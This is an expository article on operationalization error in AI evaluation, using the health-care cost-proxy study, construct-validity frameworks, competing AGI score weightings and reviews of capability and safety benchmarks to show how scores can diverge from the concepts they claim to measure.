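# Operationalization error: the gap between what an AI evaluation is about and what it measures

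## The target, the proxy and the gap between them

Evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) produce numbers: the share of test questions a model answers correctly, its place on an index, how well it predicts a text. Readers usually want to know something else, such as whether the model can reason, how intelligent it is or whether it is safe to release. Operationalization error is the part of the gap between the number and what readers want to know that would remain even if the number were perfectly accurate. For example, if students can pass a mathematics exam by memorizing the answers, marking it more carefully does not make it a test of understanding. This differs from the error in a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms high, which a better scale would fix. Psychologists, survey researchers and physicists met versions of the problem long before AI models existed.

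The gap is usually hard to see because the evaluator has no measure closer to the property of interest to compare the score with. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied an exception in American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The extra care was expensive, so health systems wanted to give it to the patients who would benefit most. They assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need, and the developer used cost as a proxy for need, training the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year.

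The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015. They had the patients' algorithm scores, later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could check the same scores against both cost and health.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs stayed close as scores rose. But the score was a poor measure of health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital's system automatically flagged patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, blood sugar and markers of kidney failure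 and anemia. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attributed this difference to barriers to access and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients. They then simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the flagged group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

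Cost was a defensible choice. The program existed partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it too judged them by how well they predicted cost. If the health systems had only wanted to predict spending, there would have been no gap between the target and the proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms in the same way, each on a different outcome, and their results are a reason to be wary of relying on correlation between measures. All three predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well, but Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under the algorithm that predicted total cost and 26.7 percent under the one that predicted chronic conditions.

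The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. But it reflects a patient's need for care more closely than cost does, which was enough to expose the problem.

### The basic terms

The *target* is the property an evaluator wants to know about, which in the hospital was need for care. Social scientists call a target a *construct* when researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending as examples. A *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands for the target, like next year's medical costs. *Operationalization* is the choice of tasks, conditions and scoring rules that turns a concept into a measurable quantity. Innovations for Poverty Action illustrates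 it with school attendance, which a researcher might measure as the percentage of days a child attended in the past month, according to the teacher's attendance sheets. The organization also warns against confusing a concept with its measure, such as intelligence with an IQ score.

*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements with the same instrument agree. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of poor reliability, in which a statistical model based on students' test scores rated a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. A measure can be reliable without being valid. Adding up hospital bills a second time gives the same total, but that doesn't show that the total reflects medical need.

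Researchers disagree over whether ordinary validity checks would have caught the hospital's problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* classes the case as a misalignment of target and proxy, and argues that a conventional validity assessment would have cleared the algorithm, because cost is a good measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach consider the case a textbook failure of construct validity, because costs reflect access to care as well as health, and patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. Much of the dispute is about what the target is. Cost may be a valid measure of how much care people use but not of how much they need, so a validity check can't begin until someone specifies which of the two they want to measure.

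Some researchers skip that step by treating the concept and its measurement as the same thing. In *AI Operationalism*, Mussgnug finds this in machine-learning work that predicts poverty statistics, and argues that naivety alone does not explain it. If need is defined as cost, there is no gap between the two, but the sicker patients below the cut-off are no better off.

### Three errors in one score

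Suppose a model scores 82 percent, plus or minus 2, on a reasoning test of 1,400 questions, each marked right or wrong. At least three things could be wrong with the claim that this model is good at reasoning.

*Sampling error* arises because the test's makers might have drawn other questions from the same pool, which the model might have found easier or harder. *Measurement error* is the difference between one measurement and the average of repeated measurements. On another run, the model might answer the same question differently, or another grader might mark the same answer differently. *Operationalization error* arises if the test measures something instead of, or in addition to, reasoning. The training data may have included many of the questions, so that the model recalls the answers, or the wrong options may be so implausible that the model can pick the right one without reasoning.

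The arithmetic behind "plus or minus 2" covers only sampling error and measurement error. A right-or-wrong mark with an average of 0.82 has a variance of 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.148. This splits into a part *Q*, which comes from some questions being harder for the model than others, and a part *R*, which comes from inconsistent marks on the same question. If the evaluator asks *n* questions and runs each one *m* times, and the marks on different questions are independent, the variance of the final score is

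*Q*/*n* + *R*/(*nm*).

Suppose *Q* is 0.100 and *R* is 0.048. One run of 1,400 questions then gives a 95 percent margin of 1.96 × √(0.148/1,400), or about 2 percentage points. Ten runs reduce the margin to about 1.7 points, and further runs hardly help because they don't reduce *Q*/*n*. Using a hundred times as many questions, with ten runs each, reduces it to about 0.2 points.

At that point the evaluator knows the model's average score on questions of this kind almost exactly. But the formula has no term for what the questions test, so no choice of *n* or *m* can show what that is. A model that scores 82 percent by reasoning gets the same result, with the same narrow margin of error, as one that scores 82 percent by remembering the answers. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Measurement in Experiments*, a methods guide for social scientists, likewise says that even an experiment with perfect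 statistical power may teach researchers nothing about their question if the indicators do not capture the concept.

The hospital case shows this with real data. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 patients. The problem persisted in the larger dataset, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost as the proxy with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the rest of the method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

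The three errors are harder to separate in practice than in the invented example. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one reading to the next. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. The average of many ruler readings approaches a person's true height if the ruler is unbiased, but the heights people report on dating websites run too high, and more so for men. A grader who always rewards long answers is also consistently biased, so more runs with the same grader won't remove the bias. This bias counts as operationalization error because the grader is part of the scoring rules. Sampling error requires a pool from which the questions were drawn. Many tests have only the questions somebody wrote, and then the objection that other questions might have been drawn is about how the makers chose to operationalize the concept. Rewording a question can also blur the categories.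 *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring mentions in AI-generated answers, points out that a new wording can reveal measurement error in the same task or turn it into a different task.

According to Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, surprisingly few benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) use statistics to draw their conclusions, so a score reported with a margin of error, such as "plus or minus 2", is already better than most. But readers may mistake that margin for all of the uncertainty. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging claims about AI systems, has evaluators state what a claim is about before they ask whether the evidence supports it. The margin is the right thing to report for the claim "this model answers about 82 percent of such questions correctly", but it leaves out the largest doubt about the claim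 "this model reasons well", which is whether the questions measure reasoning.

### What other fields call it

"Operationalization error" is not a standard term and has no agreed origin. Several fields have names for something close to it.

| Name | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | Survey research | The question asks about a different concept from the one the researcher needs |
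| Definitional uncertainty | Metrology, the science of measurement | The uncertainty that remains because the definition of a quantity leaves some details open |
| Criterion deficiency | Personnel psychology | The part of good job performance that a performance measure misses |
| Criterion contamination | Personnel psychology | The part of a performance measure that has nothing to do with good performance |

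Specification error is the closest match to operationalization error. Definitional uncertainty is narrower and affects even simple quantities. For example, a person's height is uncertain by a centimeter or two unless the definition says whether hair counts. The two terms from personnel psychology, deficiency and contamination, are perhaps the most useful in practice because they separate what a measure misses from what it wrongly includes. Medical cost was deficient as a measure of need because it missed untreated illness, and contaminated because it also reflected access to care. A reasoning test can likewise leave out whole kinds of reasoning and give credit for recall.

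Writers on data quality make similar distinctions under other names. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) separates "validity error", a mismatch between survey questions and the concept they are meant to measure, from measurement error. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for research on traces of behavior from online platforms, also treats a mismatch between construct and planned measurement as a problem of validity. Such mismatches are a particular risk with platform data because the platforms did not produce the data for the researcher's study.

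Two terms, "measurement error" and "construct", can mislead anyone who reads across fields. Some authors use "measurement error" for the entire gap. *Anticipating, avoiding, and alleviating measurement error* (Zwanenburg and Qureshi, 2019) defines it as the distance between what researchers set out to measure and what they actually measure, and divides it into conceptual, operational and inferential error. Despite its name, operational error in this paper is mostly about recording, for example when a respondent misreads a question. Conceptual error is much closer to operationalization error, for example when a researcher measures extraversion by asking how often people go to parties. *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024) describes a framework by the methodologist Edward Rigdon in which the concept is "idealized and out of reach" and the proxy is an empirical stand-in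 for it. "Construct" can mean the stand-in in this framework, whereas it more commonly means the concept.

### Why intelligence is a harder case than health need

Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a poor proxy for illness because they had a better measure to compare it with, the number of chronic conditions a patient had. Medical researchers already widely used this count to summarize a patient's health. It was based on diagnoses rather than bills, and laboratory results supported it. The count is open to dispute, but hardly anyone would argue that spending is a better guide to how sick a patient is. So when the two measures disagreed, cost was clearly the one to doubt.

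Intelligence has no agreed measure. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct "essentially contested" when people understand it in several ways that may conflict, and they warn that a single operationalization is then unlikely to capture it. They are writing about fairness, but the description fits intelligence at least as well. Some people use the word to mean the ability to learn new tasks quickly, and others use it to mean breadth of knowledge or success at long and difficult work. An AI model can be far ahead on one of these and behind on another. People still propose measures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

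An evaluator who doubts such a proposal can compare it with other tests, but those are proxies too. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share a defect. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores for the risk of reoffending, which would probably correlate with one another because the models behind them all count arrests instead of crimes. If one test ranks model A above model B and another reverses the order, either test may be flawed, or they may measure different things that people call intelligence.

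## How a concept becomes a score, and what is lost at each step

A framework from political science helps evaluators distinguish a poor test of one concept from a good test of another. Robert Adcock and David Collier published it in 2001, arguing that their colleagues paid too little attention to whether measures matched concepts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted it to generative AI in *Position*.

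The framework has four levels. The *background concept* is the range of meanings people give a word such as "reasoning". The *systematized concept* is the explicit definition an evaluator chooses. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures and tools that produce numbers, including classifiers, instructions for human graders and scoring rules. The *measurements* are those numbers. Wallach and colleagues use "operationalization" only for the step from the systematized concept to the instruments, but a gap between target and proxy can arise at any step, including the choice of definition.

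### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues' main example is an evaluator who wants to know how much of an AI system's output demeans social groups.

*Systematization* turns the background concept into a definition that specifies what to look for. The background concept covers every social group and every sense of "demeaning", and the evaluator might narrow the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. A general definition, such as text with dehumanizing or offensive associations, is still too vague to measure. So the evaluator turns to fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics for observable signs, and finds that demeaning text often equates a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a variable that records how often the pattern occurs in a response. The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the indicators,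 and in this example adds them up.

The resulting definition may be incomplete, because the patterns above don't cover common slurs or the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Adding up the counts is also a substantive choice, because it treats comparing people to a disease and comparing them to an object as equally demeaning.

*Operationalization* turns the definition into instruments. To label the responses, the evaluator might choose sociolinguists, who are good at spotting linguistic patterns, or members of the groups concerned, who have relevant experience. Crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. The evaluator then writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and tests them in a pilot study. Even with a good definition, the guidelines may be ambiguous, or a software bug may leave an indicator out of the total.

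*Application* means using the instruments on a set of responses to get measurements. The main danger is that these responses differ from the ones the evaluator cares about.

In *interrogation*, the evaluator goes back from the measurements to check the earlier levels and revises whatever turns out to be wrong. The evaluator might show the definition to members of the groups, or compare the counts with those from another instrument.

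According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often skip systematization and go straight from a background concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, come with general definitions of a stereotype but no account of what one looks like in practice. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to use their own understanding of the term. Some may have counted a true generalization about a group as a stereotype while others didn't, but their judgments went into the same score. Tests of mathematical reasoning have a similar problem. MATH relates mathematical reasoning to problem-solving, while FrontierMath relates it to what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even if neither test is faulty.

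### The amount, the instances and the population

Even a well-defined concept doesn't fully determine what a number means. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) points out that every measurement task has the form "measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*". It argues that evaluators should define, operationalize and apply all four parts with equal care. In one of its examples, an evaluator measures a tutoring system's average (amount) performance (concept) on questions (instances) from a Korean mathematics exam (population). The exam is a convenient source of questions, but the ones students bring to a tutor may be quite different.

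A poor choice of population can make a result badly misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a company that wants to know how often its search chatbot stereotypes people in ordinary use. If the company takes its data from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad responses, it will greatly overestimate the rate.

The choice of instance matters because a response that looks harmless alone, such as "Yes, most of them are", may express a stereotype when read with the user's question. The amount can be an average, a rate or a total, and the choice can change how models compare. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below the required standard 12.5 percent of the time.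 But the researchers' rough estimate of total potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59 percent and Claude's at 3 percent. The rate is more useful to a parent choosing between the two models, and the total to a health agency deciding where to intervene.

The framework doesn't specify which of these questions an evaluator should ask. Chouldechova and colleagues list this as a major limitation, along with the lack of guidance on how to interpret the results or what decisions to base on them.

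### What a score misses and what it wrongly includes

Wallach and colleagues write that a systematized concept should reflect "those—and only those" phenomena that define the concept or result from it. A measure can therefore fail by leaving out part of the construct (*under-coverage*) or by picking up something outside it (*contamination*). These correspond to what personnel psychologists call deficiency and contamination in measures of job performance.

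*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives an example of under-coverage from mathematics. Some benchmarks reuse questions from the AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, which have often been difficult for language models. Under-coverage can also occur when a test measures a possible cause of harm but not whether harm follows. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) explains that a test can show how often a system makes factual errors, but whether those errors mislead anyone also depends on who uses the system and in what context. A test of factual accuracy therefore covers only part of the risk of misinformation.

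As an example of contamination, Bean and colleagues cite tests that require answers in a strict format, such as JSON. A model may solve the problem and still lose marks for getting the format wrong, so the score partly reflects formatting skill. They suggest testing that skill separately or letting the model try again.

AI researchers usually use "contamination" more narrowly to mean the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which is better called *data contamination*. It can also cause construct contamination, because the score then reflects memory as well as skill. Bean and colleagues think this probably happened with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, since models did significantly worse on new, similar questions.

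Fixing one fault can make the other worse. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score and leave little room for formatting errors, but they rarely resemble the way people use AI. Free-text answers are more realistic, but the graders' preferences can affect the score.

### An example: a definition of AGI

The background concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unusually broad. Some people mean a machine that can do anything a human mind can do, and others have economic effects in mind. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a similar view. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

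*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify all three. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To make this more precise, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory over decades with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory and co-wrote the paper, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from this list and built the paper's ten abilities from the rest. Each counts for 10 percent of the total score, and 100 percent means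 AGI.

They then divided each ability into narrower skills and attached example tasks. Mathematics, for instance, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, worth two points each. Calculus counts as much as deduction, a reasoning skill. To test long-term memory storage, an evaluator might ask the model to summarize the ending of a story the user shared the day before. Evaluators grade the systems by hand, using the best tests available rather than a fixed dataset, and different graders may arrive at different totals.

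When Hendrycks and colleagues applied the definition, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the two sets of scores still show how much the result depends on the evaluators' choices.

Many of these choices were conceptual. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult as the standard, used a theory of human abilities as a guide, and limited the scope to cognition, excluding physical skills. The choice of weights was also conceptual, because a systematized concept includes the rule for combining the indicators. The operational choices included the example tasks, the graders' judgments and the decision to run GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode.

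*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to judge claims about AGI, credits the definition with a stable foundation because its proponents can't rewrite the underlying theory to suit themselves. But the paper also criticizes the definition because the theory doesn't settle how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the abilities, treat memory or calculate the total.

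The choice of which abilities to measure can by itself halve a system's score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality based on the same theory of human abilities, but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability because of its importance in human cognition. A system with perfect marks for cognition and zero for sensory and motor ability would score 50 percent.

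### How the weights change the total

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because using them amounts to a strong claim that all ten abilities matter equally. In studies of people, some abilities, such as reasoning, are more closely related to general intelligence than others, such as speed. Reynolds proposes weights that reflect this and offers one set as an illustration. The table applies that set to the published scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

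| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | 14% |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | 8% |
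| Speed | 30 | 30 | 6% |
| **Total, equal weights** | **27** | **57** | |
| **Total, Reynolds's weights** | **30** | **64** | |

GPT-5 gains seven points under the illustrative weights without answering any question differently. This is odd, because one of Reynolds's main complaints is that equal weights give too high a score to systems that can't form lasting memories. But the illustrative weights reduce the share of long-term memory storage from 10 to 7 percent, so GPT-5 loses fewer points for failing it completely.

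Dividing the abilities differently has a similar effect. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which gives long-term memory a fifth of the total. If they had averaged the two scores into one and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61 percent. If each of the original ten abilities could instead be weighted anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, GPT-5's total could range from 43.5 to 70.5 percent.

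The weights would matter less in scoring a person. People who are strong in one of these abilities tend to be strong in the others, so different weights usually produce similar totals. GPT-5's scores on the abilities range from 0 to 100, so its total depends more on the weights. The ten abilities come from a theory based on how they vary together in people, and an AI system need not have the same pattern.

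Some conclusions hold for any choice of weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But when each of two models is better on at least one ability, the weights can decide which model comes first.

The total also depends on the decision to add the scores up. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a system could look general while failing completely at something essential. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages called generalized means. To calculate one, raise each of the ten scores to a power *p*, take the ordinary average of the results, and raise that to the power 1/*p*:

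((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then scores 24 percent, compared with 58 percent in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 percent.

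Hendrycks and colleagues have some reason to accept this criticism, because they compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts, which fits Fourati's measure better than their own sum. But Fourati's method requires arbitrary choices too. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16 percent. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8 percent. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to the 18 percent that a more powerful version of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support, because the 18 percent depends on how hard the test's makers chose to make the puzzles.

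Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading", since a system could score 90 percent and still be unable to remember anything new. They recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. This avoids the problem of weighting the ten abilities, but each score is itself a weighted sum of narrower skills. For example, avoiding false statements accounts for 40 percent of the score for retrieving long-term memories.

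A model's score can depend as much on the test conditions as on the model's weights. In ARC-AGI-3, AI agents have to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent with the testers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Which result is the better measure depends on whether "the model" includes a record of its earlier reasoning, and that is partly a conceptual question. Hendrycks and colleagues faced a similar question about the ability to work with very long texts. They treat it as working memory and give no credit for it under long-term storage, even though developers often use it as a substitute.

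### How benchmark makers handle these steps

Bean and colleagues studied how often developers of language-model benchmarks make such decisions explicitly. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out clearly unsuitable articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its developers based on the results.

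| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Used only convenience samples | 12.3% |
| Used convenience samples along with other methods | 27.0% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

More than a fifth of the benchmarks had no definition of their target. The reviewers judged 47.8 percent of the existing definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about two in five of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The missing definitions are more worrying than the contested ones. Any definition of intelligence or harm will have critics, so a contested definition can still be a good one, but without a definition nobody can say whether the tasks fit the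 target.

A convenience sample consists of whatever material is easy to get, such as questions from an existing exam. This is risky because the material may have been selected for a different purpose, as the AIME questions were. Separately, the low figure for statistical tests means that most benchmark papers didn't quantify even sampling and measurement error, which are much easier to estimate than operationalization error.

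These percentages are approximate. Judging whether a definition is contested isn't easy, and when two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate, at .524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out anything from 2025 or later and benchmarks that AI companies released without publishing them at these conferences. But modest coding errors wouldn't change the overall picture, and Bean and colleagues found a weakness of some kind in almost every article.

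### Safety scores as proxies of proxies

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and describe an additional problem, a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. The makers first reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of scenarios or prompts, and then reduce the model's responses to a number. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot will help people commit violent crimes. It writes several hundred dangerous requests to stand in for what criminals might do. It then uses a second model to count how many the chatbot refuses, and treats the refusal rate as a proxy for how the chatbot handled the requests.

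Yu and colleagues found that 68 percent of the benchmarks used isolated, single-turn exchanges, so they would miss cases where a user gradually talks a model into helping. Seventy-nine percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, under which a rude remark and a recipe for a bomb count as equal failures if both break the rules. Only 38 percent based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. As a result, readers can't tell what a change in the score means. If a model's toxicity score falls by half, users' exposure to harm may fall by much more or much less.

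Capability benchmarks also turn a concept into tasks and then into a number, but their tasks are often closer to the concept. Solving a math test problem is a way of doing mathematics, even if the problem isn't typical. But refusing a request in a safety test doesn't prevent any harm, because nobody was going to act on the answer. The harm the test is about depends on people and circumstances outside it.

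### Does a definition only move the dispute?

A skeptic could object that systematization resolves nothing, because people who argued about whether a model is intelligent will now argue about whether the definition of intelligence is right. Reynolds and Fourati did this with the definition of AGI.

Wallach and colleagues accept that an explicit definition doesn't end the disagreement, but argue that it lets more people see the disagreement and take part in it. Anyone who measures a contested concept has to include some of its meanings and leave out others. Without a written definition, these choices exist only in classifiers and scoring code, which few people other than AI researchers can examine. For example, a disability advocate who can't read the code can still read a list of demeaning patterns and notice that one is missing.

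An explicit definition also gives validity checks something definite to test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) use the example of hate speech in an earlier version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. The term can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing in society. The same classifier might measure one well and the other poorly, so the question of whether it measures "hate speech" has no single answer. They also say that their approach is not a panacea and will often reveal how far an evaluation falls short of what its designers hoped for.

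The AGI example supports their reply. Because Hendrycks and colleagues published their list of abilities, weights and scores, critics could identify the choices they disagreed with and calculate how other choices would change the score. Nobody could do this with Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived. But publishing the choices didn't produce agreement on them. Reynolds's weights raise GPT-5's score to 64 percent, while Fourati's measure lowers it to 24 percent. Both start from essentially the same test results, so no further testing of GPT-5 could show which is right.

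## Why the target often cannot be measured directly

Evaluators can't check the competing totals against how intelligent GPT-5 really is, for four separate reasons. First, a capability is a disposition, and evaluators see only particular performances. Second, "general" ability has no boundary, so there is no defined set of tasks to sample fairly. Third, people disagree about what words like "intelligence" mean. Fourth, even if they agreed, they would have no independent standard to check a test against. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, a perfect definition of intelligence would end the disagreement but still leave no way to check the test.

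### A capability is a disposition

A capability is a disposition, which means that it consists in what a model would do under certain conditions. Solubility is also a disposition, so a lump of sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet. Saying that a model can solve mazes means that it would solve them if someone set them, including mazes that nobody will ever draw. An evaluator sees only what the model did with a particular set of mazes on one occasion.

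Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates performance from capability for this reason. An 80 percent success rate on a set of mazes is a measure of performance, which depends on the mazes as much as on the model. If the mazes were trivial, a poor solver could reach the same rate. Burden would rather report a capability, such as the largest maze the system can reliably solve, because it should stay the same when the mix of easy and hard mazes changes. To find it, the evaluator has to know what makes a maze hard and infer the capability from how success falls as difficulty rises.

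The inference fails if success doesn't fall in that way. Burden imagines the chess computer Deep Blue beating a world champion and losing to an amateur, which would make it hard to say how good at chess it was. Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. A success usually shows that the model can do the task, unless it guessed or remembered the answer, but a failure may only show that the instructions were unclear or the time was too short. For example, GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 was partly due to the testers' software.

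Chemists can measure solubility, even though it is a disposition, because they know which conditions matter, mainly the solvent and the temperature, and because sugar behaves the same way each time. AI evaluators have no such short list of conditions. If mazes differ in three features with ten possible values each, there are 1,000 kinds of maze. With six features there are a million. Burden points out that the number of samples needed to cover the possibilities equally well therefore grows exponentially with the number of features. This is a serious problem for safety, where a single untested combination may produce the dangerous response. It matters much less for estimating an average, because a random sample gives a good estimate however large the pool is.

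### "General" ability has no boundary

General ability can't be estimated by sampling because there is no pool of possible questions to sample from. When a pool does exist, its size hardly matters. A pollster can estimate the opinions of 200 million voters by asking a thousand of them, and the margin of error of about 2 points on a test of 1,400 questions would hardly change if the pool grew from a hundred thousand questions to a billion.

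Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), compare "general" benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that supposedly contains everything in the world. Grover visits and finds a room for carrots, a hall for tall things and finally a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. The museum could not have contained everything, however many rooms it added.

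Researchers have treated two benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE, as evidence of general ability. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. One analysis found that 45 percent of the photographs came from the United States and only about 1 percent each from China and India. GLUE is meant to test general language understanding, but all its tasks are in English. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. In January 2021 Microsoft nevertheless called an above-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, "an important milestone toward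 general AI".

Some of these faults can be fixed, for example by collecting more photographs from India or adding tasks in Hindi. The deeper objection is that even a careful designer with unlimited money would not know when the collection was complete, or how much of each thing to include. Suppose a model solves 95 percent of small mazes and 40 percent of large ones. It scores 84 percent on a test with four small mazes for every large one, and 51 percent if the proportions are reversed. An evaluator could at least find out which sizes of maze people need solved, but nobody knows what share of "all tasks" consists of playing chess or comforting a friend.

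When psychologists test people, the exact selection of tasks and their weights matter less because people's abilities tend to be correlated. GPT-5's uneven scores are a reason to doubt that AI evaluators can rely on a similar correlation.

Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for concrete, limited tasks and studying broader abilities by other methods, such as analyzing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what changes. Their argument does not undermine claims about limited tasks. For example, a company that wants to know how accurately a model translates its customers' letters can test the model on a sample of those letters.

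### People mean different things by the word

A concept that has no core even for one person is harder to measure than one that people define differently. If two people mean different things by "intelligence", each can still write down a definition and measure that.

Some concepts group together many related features. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-authors call these *Ballung* concepts, from the German for a dense cluster. Mussgnug applies the idea to poverty. Being poor in Berlin is different from being poor in sub-Saharan Africa, and a government planning for the next twenty years needs different information from an aid agency responding to a crisis. An index based on whether a household owns a car or a television reflects long-term wealth, but it would barely change in the months after a failed harvest. Neither the government nor the agency is wrong about what poverty is,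 but they need to measure different parts of the cluster.

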